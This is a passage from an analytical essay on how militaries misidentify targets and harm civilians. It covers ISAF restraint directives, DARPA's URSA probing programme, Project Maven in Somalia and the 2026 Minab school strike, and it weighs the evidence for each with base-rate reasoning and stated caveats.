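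In most other cases, the attackers had a genuine target and hit people nearby. More precise weapons can protect such bystanders. But Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that a precise weapon doesn't protect a civilian whom the attackers have mistaken for the target.

It isn't entirely clear whether the "half" refers to casualties or incidents. CNA applies it to casualties, while Lawfare quotes experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and applied it to those. The two shares can differ a great deal. If five mistaken attacks kill one person each, and five attacks on real targets kill nine bystanders each, misidentification accounts for half the incidents but a tenth of the deaths.

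Both versions also depend on someone recognising that the victims were civilians. If soldiers shoot a farmer and report him as an insurgent, the case isn't counted. Misidentified people are more likely than bystanders to be left out this way, so the true share may be higher than half. The share also isn't an error rate, because it doesn't include attacks that hit the right people.

### Orders to hold fire in Afghanistan

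Lewis's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), written for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, is the fullest official account of what the US military tried. Enemy fighters in Afghanistan wore no uniforms, so troops found positive identification difficult and relied more on self-defence against apparent hostile intent. In July 2002, the crew of an American gunship saw gunfire from the ground at Deh Rawud and attacked what turned out to be a wedding party. By the end of 2008, the United States and its allies had caused nearly 40% of civilian deaths, according to UN data that Reid cites in *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm*.

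The commander of ISAF, the NATO-led force, issued a tactical directive in 2007 to reduce civilian casualties, and his successor rewrote it in 2008. Lewis found that these early efforts failed to prevent further incidents with many victims. After another such incident, at Bala Balouk in May 2009, ISAF's leaders limited airstrikes and night raids and encouraged "tactical patience", which means continuing to watch when there is no need to fire at once. Trainers in the United States also took soldiers through real cases and taught them to use non-lethal weapons, and a dedicated staff counted civilian casualties and looked for their causes.

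Civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces then fell 59%, from 828 in 2008 to 341 in 2013, according to UN figures cited by Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* reports that civilian deaths caused by ISAF had fallen 69% by 2012. The UN figures also include deaths caused by the Afghan government's own forces.

Neither source counts misidentified people separately, but the totals allow a rough minimum estimate of how much their deaths fell. If misidentification caused 50 of every 100 deaths that ISAF caused at the start, a 69% fall in total deaths leaves 31. Even if troops had misidentified all 31 people, deaths from misidentification fell from 50 to 31, or by 38%. The true fall was probably larger, since some of the 31 must have been bystanders. The estimate depends on the assumption that misidentification caused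 half the deaths at the start, and reliable military figures exist only from 2009.

### What the restraint cost

Lewis found "no apparent cost" to missions and no increase in friendly casualties from strict rules, which critics fear get soldiers killed. According to War on the Rocks, deaths in firefights should have risen if troops had died for lack of air support, but the rate of troop deaths in ground fighting was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006.

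This is reassuring, but it compares only two years. Armour and medical care can improve during a long war, so the rate might have fallen further without the restrictions. The comparison also doesn't count the missions that commanders abandoned or the insurgents who escaped and attacked later.

Some rules meant to protect civilians have slowed operations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, recalls planners telling him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take over 45 days. He blamed a requirement, for some targets, to be completely certain that no civilian would be harmed. Such a delay can also endanger civilians, because information about a target may be out of date by the time it is approved.

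### How much of the fall came from the orders

The number of American troops in Afghanistan roughly tripled between the end of 2008 and 2010, so a drop in troop numbers can't explain an early fall in civilian deaths caused by ISAF. From 2011 foreign forces began to leave and Afghan forces took over more of the fighting, so part of the later fall would have happened whatever the rules were.

Troops may also have killed fewer civilians without getting any better at recognising them. *Minimizing civilian harm in populated areas* (2017) notes that several of the directives restricted certain weapons dropped from the air. If soldiers call in fewer airstrikes, they kill fewer farmers and bystanders, and probably fewer insurgents. In signal detection terms, they have raised their threshold, but their d′ may not have changed. Tactical patience could also raise d′, because someone who watches longer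 may see the farmer put down his tool and go home. Nobody has published the figures that would separate the two effects.

Accounts also differ on how well the directives worked. According to Type Investigations (2013), Lewis and Sarah Sewall of Harvard found in a military study that the directives were less effective than they should have been. Lewis's later account is more favourable but mixed. He found that a directive worked better when it addressed the actual causes of incidents, and that some guidance accidentally removed non-lethal options. I therefore doubt that a general order to be careful would achieve much by itself.

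 Training, counting and analysis came with the later directives, and they may have mattered as much as the wording.

In 2017, the Trump administration relaxed the rules for airstrikes in Afghanistan. *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties* (Gul, 2020) reports that Brown University's Costs of War project blamed this decision for a 330% rise in civilian deaths from airstrikes. The US military called the analysis "one-sided" and said it relied on disputed data. A fall after the rules tightened and a rise after they loosened are better evidence together than either is alone, but both could reflect the number of strikes more than the accuracy of each one.

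### Testing a suspicion before firing

Commanders can also require troops to look for evidence that would prove them wrong, such as by checking a second source that doesn't share the first one's faults. For example, a closer camera can show that the "rifle" is a sickle.

Another measure is to appoint a reviewer to argue that the target is innocent. Lewis told PBS that the military's procedures rest on implicit assumptions, which is why the same patterns of error recur. A reviewer can challenge these assumptions by estimating how often innocent people do the thing that looks suspicious, which a suspicious team tends to neglect. Suppose the team thinks a fighter driving down a certain road would stop at a certain house 90% of the time. The reviewer asks how often other drivers stop there. If the answer is 60%, perhaps because the house is also a shop, the stop has a likelihood ratio of only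 1.5. The reviewer needs local knowledge and enough authority to delay the attack. There seem to be no published figures on how many mistaken strikes such reviewers have prevented.

Waiting gives the team more to look at, but the crew in Kabul watched an aid worker for eight hours and still killed him. Lewis also studied American airstrikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. According to Common Dreams (2013), he found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. Drones can usually watch for longer, so this finding is a reason not to treat observation time as a safeguard. The comparison wasn't controlled, though, because drones and crewed aircraft may have had different kinds of targets.

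Troops can also give a warning and see how the person responds. US forces in Iraq did this at checkpoints and from convoys, in a procedure called escalation of force. Over 500 civilians still became casualties in these incidents in the first half of 2005. Commanders made a greater effort to reduce the casualties from the middle of that year, and observers widely considered it successful, but forces later still lacked non-lethal equipment and training. Lewis found that flares and laser dazzlers (bright lights that get a driver's attention) had prevented some shootings in Afghanistan, though troops didn't always have or use them.

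### DARPA's attempt to provoke a response

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to develop this idea in its Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) programme. Drones and ground robots would send people a message or signal and measure how they reacted, before any soldier met them. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* specifies that a human would still make the final decision.

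In Nextgov/FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root explained that soldiers at a checkpoint may have 15 seconds to decide whether a speeding van is full of explosives or children. The van looks the same from outside in either case, but a stop sign and a flare each give the driver a chance to behave differently.

Suppose 10,000 vans approach the sign and ten of them carry bombs. Bombers ignore the sign 95% of the time, and ordinary drivers miss it 5% of the time. The test clears about 9,500 innocent vans, leaving about 500 innocent vans and nine or ten with bombs. A van that fails the test therefore has only about a 2% chance of carrying a bomb.

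If a flare works as well as the sign and independently of it, a van that fails both tests has a 27% chance of carrying a bomb. The chance is only 3.5% if half of the innocent drivers who missed the sign also don't respond to the flare, perhaps because of failed brakes or panic.

The tests are much better at showing that someone is not hostile than at showing that someone is. Root seemed to agree, saying he preferred to see URSA as a way to let civilians leave. But he was inconsistent about people who stay. He said that anyone left after a warning "would then have hostile intent", then acknowledged that a person might be deaf, not have heard the warning or have a good reason to be outside.

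The probe can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Root pointed out that an innocent person might throw a rock at a drone that flew in his face, and that suspects who get angry under interrogation are often innocent. An enemy who knows the test can pass by obeying the first instruction. DARPA consulted ethicists before it hired any contractors, but Root told Defense One he didn't know whether the technology would work.

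DARPA held trials of URSA in which a contractor, Ravenswood Solutions, supplied 150 role players, some hostile and some not, who reacted to the system's probes while instruments recorded everyone's position. Because the organisers knew which role players were hostile, they could have calculated a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Neither figure seems to be public, so there is no good evidence that URSA could recognise hostile intent. Even good results would have needed caution, because an actor playing a frightened resident isn't in danger and may react as he thinks the scenario requires.

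DARPA continued with a related programme called NEED. Route Fifty (2020) gives the example of a man sitting near a military position who may be watching it or waiting for a bus. A driverless vehicle blocks his view, and the soldiers see whether he moves to look past it. This is a clever test because it hardly inconveniences him, though someone waiting for a bus might also move to see the road. When DARPA sought ideas for using driverless vehicles this way, it still described human inference as "our most reliable method" for judging who may be a threat, according to The Sociable.

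### Software that looks for overlooked civilians

Lewis and Ilachinski think artificial intelligence would be more useful for finding reasons not to fire. Drawing on several thousand incidents, they suggest four uses:

- Software could watch the area around a target and alert the crew if anyone else appears.
- It could compare new pictures with those that planners used to estimate the danger to civilians, and point out changes such as extra vehicles beside a building.
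- It could warn that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew had been following.
- It could look for protected symbols, such as a red cross, that the crew has missed.

These alerts have a great advantage over a program that identifies enemies, because a false alarm only delays a strike. Suppose overlooked civilians are present at 50 of 1,000 planned strikes. Software that detects 90% of these cases and raises a false alarm at 10% of the other strikes would correctly stop 45 strikes and needlessly delay 95. About two thirds of its alerts would be wrong. That error rate would be terrible in a weapon that fired on each alert, but it may be acceptable when an alert only causes a delay. The delay matters more if the target is about to escape or attack, and a crew that sees too many false alerts may start to ignore them.

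The software also has to avoid giving crews false reassurance. It would miss civilians at five of the 50 strikes, where a crew that took the lack of an alert as proof that the street was empty would be worse off. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Australian field experiments with recognising protected symbols, but they found no armed force that was choosing equipment for how well it protects civilians. Their case is well argued, but it is mostly a proposal, with no evidence from combat that such alerts save lives.

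### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven, the best-known American targeting software, had a different purpose. Its programs detect people and vehicles in video. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined what happened after the military introduced the programs in Somalia. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, published the analysis with The Intercept on 18 November 2026.

Shabibi describes a 2019 attack in Barisha, Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The journalist Katrina Manson writes in her book on Maven that the software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A man called Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results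 of a second review.

If this account is right, the software correctly classified the object as a vehicle, but the commander couldn't learn from it who was inside or where they were going. Without the alert, the men might have driven past unnoticed, so better detection can endanger civilians when identification doesn't improve too.

For Somalia, the study compares the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike below are calculated.

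| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate per strike accounts for only 19 of the 54 additional deaths. A few especially deadly attacks could produce a difference of that size. The rise from 1 in 7 to just over 1 in 5 could also be due to chance, since a gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk hadn't changed.

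The rules for strikes had changed too. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then commanded US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". The looser rules covered all of the second period but only about nine months of the first. Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven arrived. The military counted 35 in 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019).

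The casualty figures are disputed. The US military has said the armed group al-Shabaab coerced residents into making false claims, while Amnesty International found evidence of deaths that the military denied. Airwars used the lowest documented number of deaths, but a change in reporting bias between the two periods would still distort the comparison.

Shabibi acknowledges these limits. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used the software, so the study can't compare those strikes with others. The study fairly concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. It doesn't show that Maven increased harm, and it can't rule out that the software prevented some deaths while looser rules caused others. The Pentagon could learn much more by comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same region and months. It would also need to check whether the software led to more strikes, because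 a program could lower deaths per strike and still raise total deaths by finding more targets.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials.

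The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite pictures that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. A planner using an older outline of the base would have counted the school as part of it.

This makes outdated target data a plausible explanation, but the pictures can't show which records the planners used or how the building became a target. They also provide no evidence that a classifier mistook a school for a military building. The two errors are easy to confuse because both mislabel a building. In a classifier error, the program mislabels a current picture. With outdated data, the label may have been correct when someone first recorded it, but nobody checked whether it still was.

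Classifier errors and outdated records also need different remedies. Better training might correct a classifier, but it would not fix an old record that no program or person re-examines. For that, planners need to date every entry and check it again before each attack. Lewis and Ilachinski's proposal to compare old and new pictures could have helped in Minab, since such software might detect a change like a new wall. Palantir, which makes Maven's main display, also sells a tool that requires operators to check chosen data sources for nearby schools and hospitals, but it can help only if one of those sources lists the school.

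Faster targeting can make old data more dangerous even if the software never mislabels anything. If 1% of the entries in a target file are out of date, a force that attacks ten of them in a day will probably not hit a wrong building, but one that attacks 1,000 will hit about ten. People can catch these errors only if they have time to check each entry. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

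### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

Much of what the US military learned in one war didn't reach forces fighting in another. Lewis found that lessons from Iraqi checkpoints hadn't reached troops in Afghanistan, and that lessons about airstrikes in Afghanistan hadn't reached the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011. In early 2022 the RAND Corporation reached a similar conclusion about 20 years of war. Crews have no reason to change how they identify targets if they never learn that they killed a civilian, and according to Coffee or Die, RAND found that even people involved in an incident often never saw the results of the investigation.

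Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, ordered reforms, and in August 2022 the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Lawfare reports that the department hired about 166 people, issued a formal policy and set up permanent institutions. The plan also included instructions to use AI tools to reduce the risk to civilians. It was meant to apply to every kind of war. The Pentagon commissioned *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the plan would work in a major war.

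The programme had little time to show results before the Pentagon, under Hegseth, moved in early 2025 to close the offices that ran it, though Congress had established one of them, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, by law. The Pentagon has continued some of the reporting that Congress requires. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) describes a Pentagon report acknowledging that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians.

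Nobody has shown that the programme's staff would have reviewed the Minab target or noticed the wall, so this evidence does not justify blaming the cuts for that attack. The deaths in Yemen and Iran also do not show that mistaken attacks have become more common, because the United States was fighting on a much larger scale. Measuring the effect of the cuts would require the Pentagon to publish how many strikes it carried out before and after them, and how many hit misidentified people or buildings.
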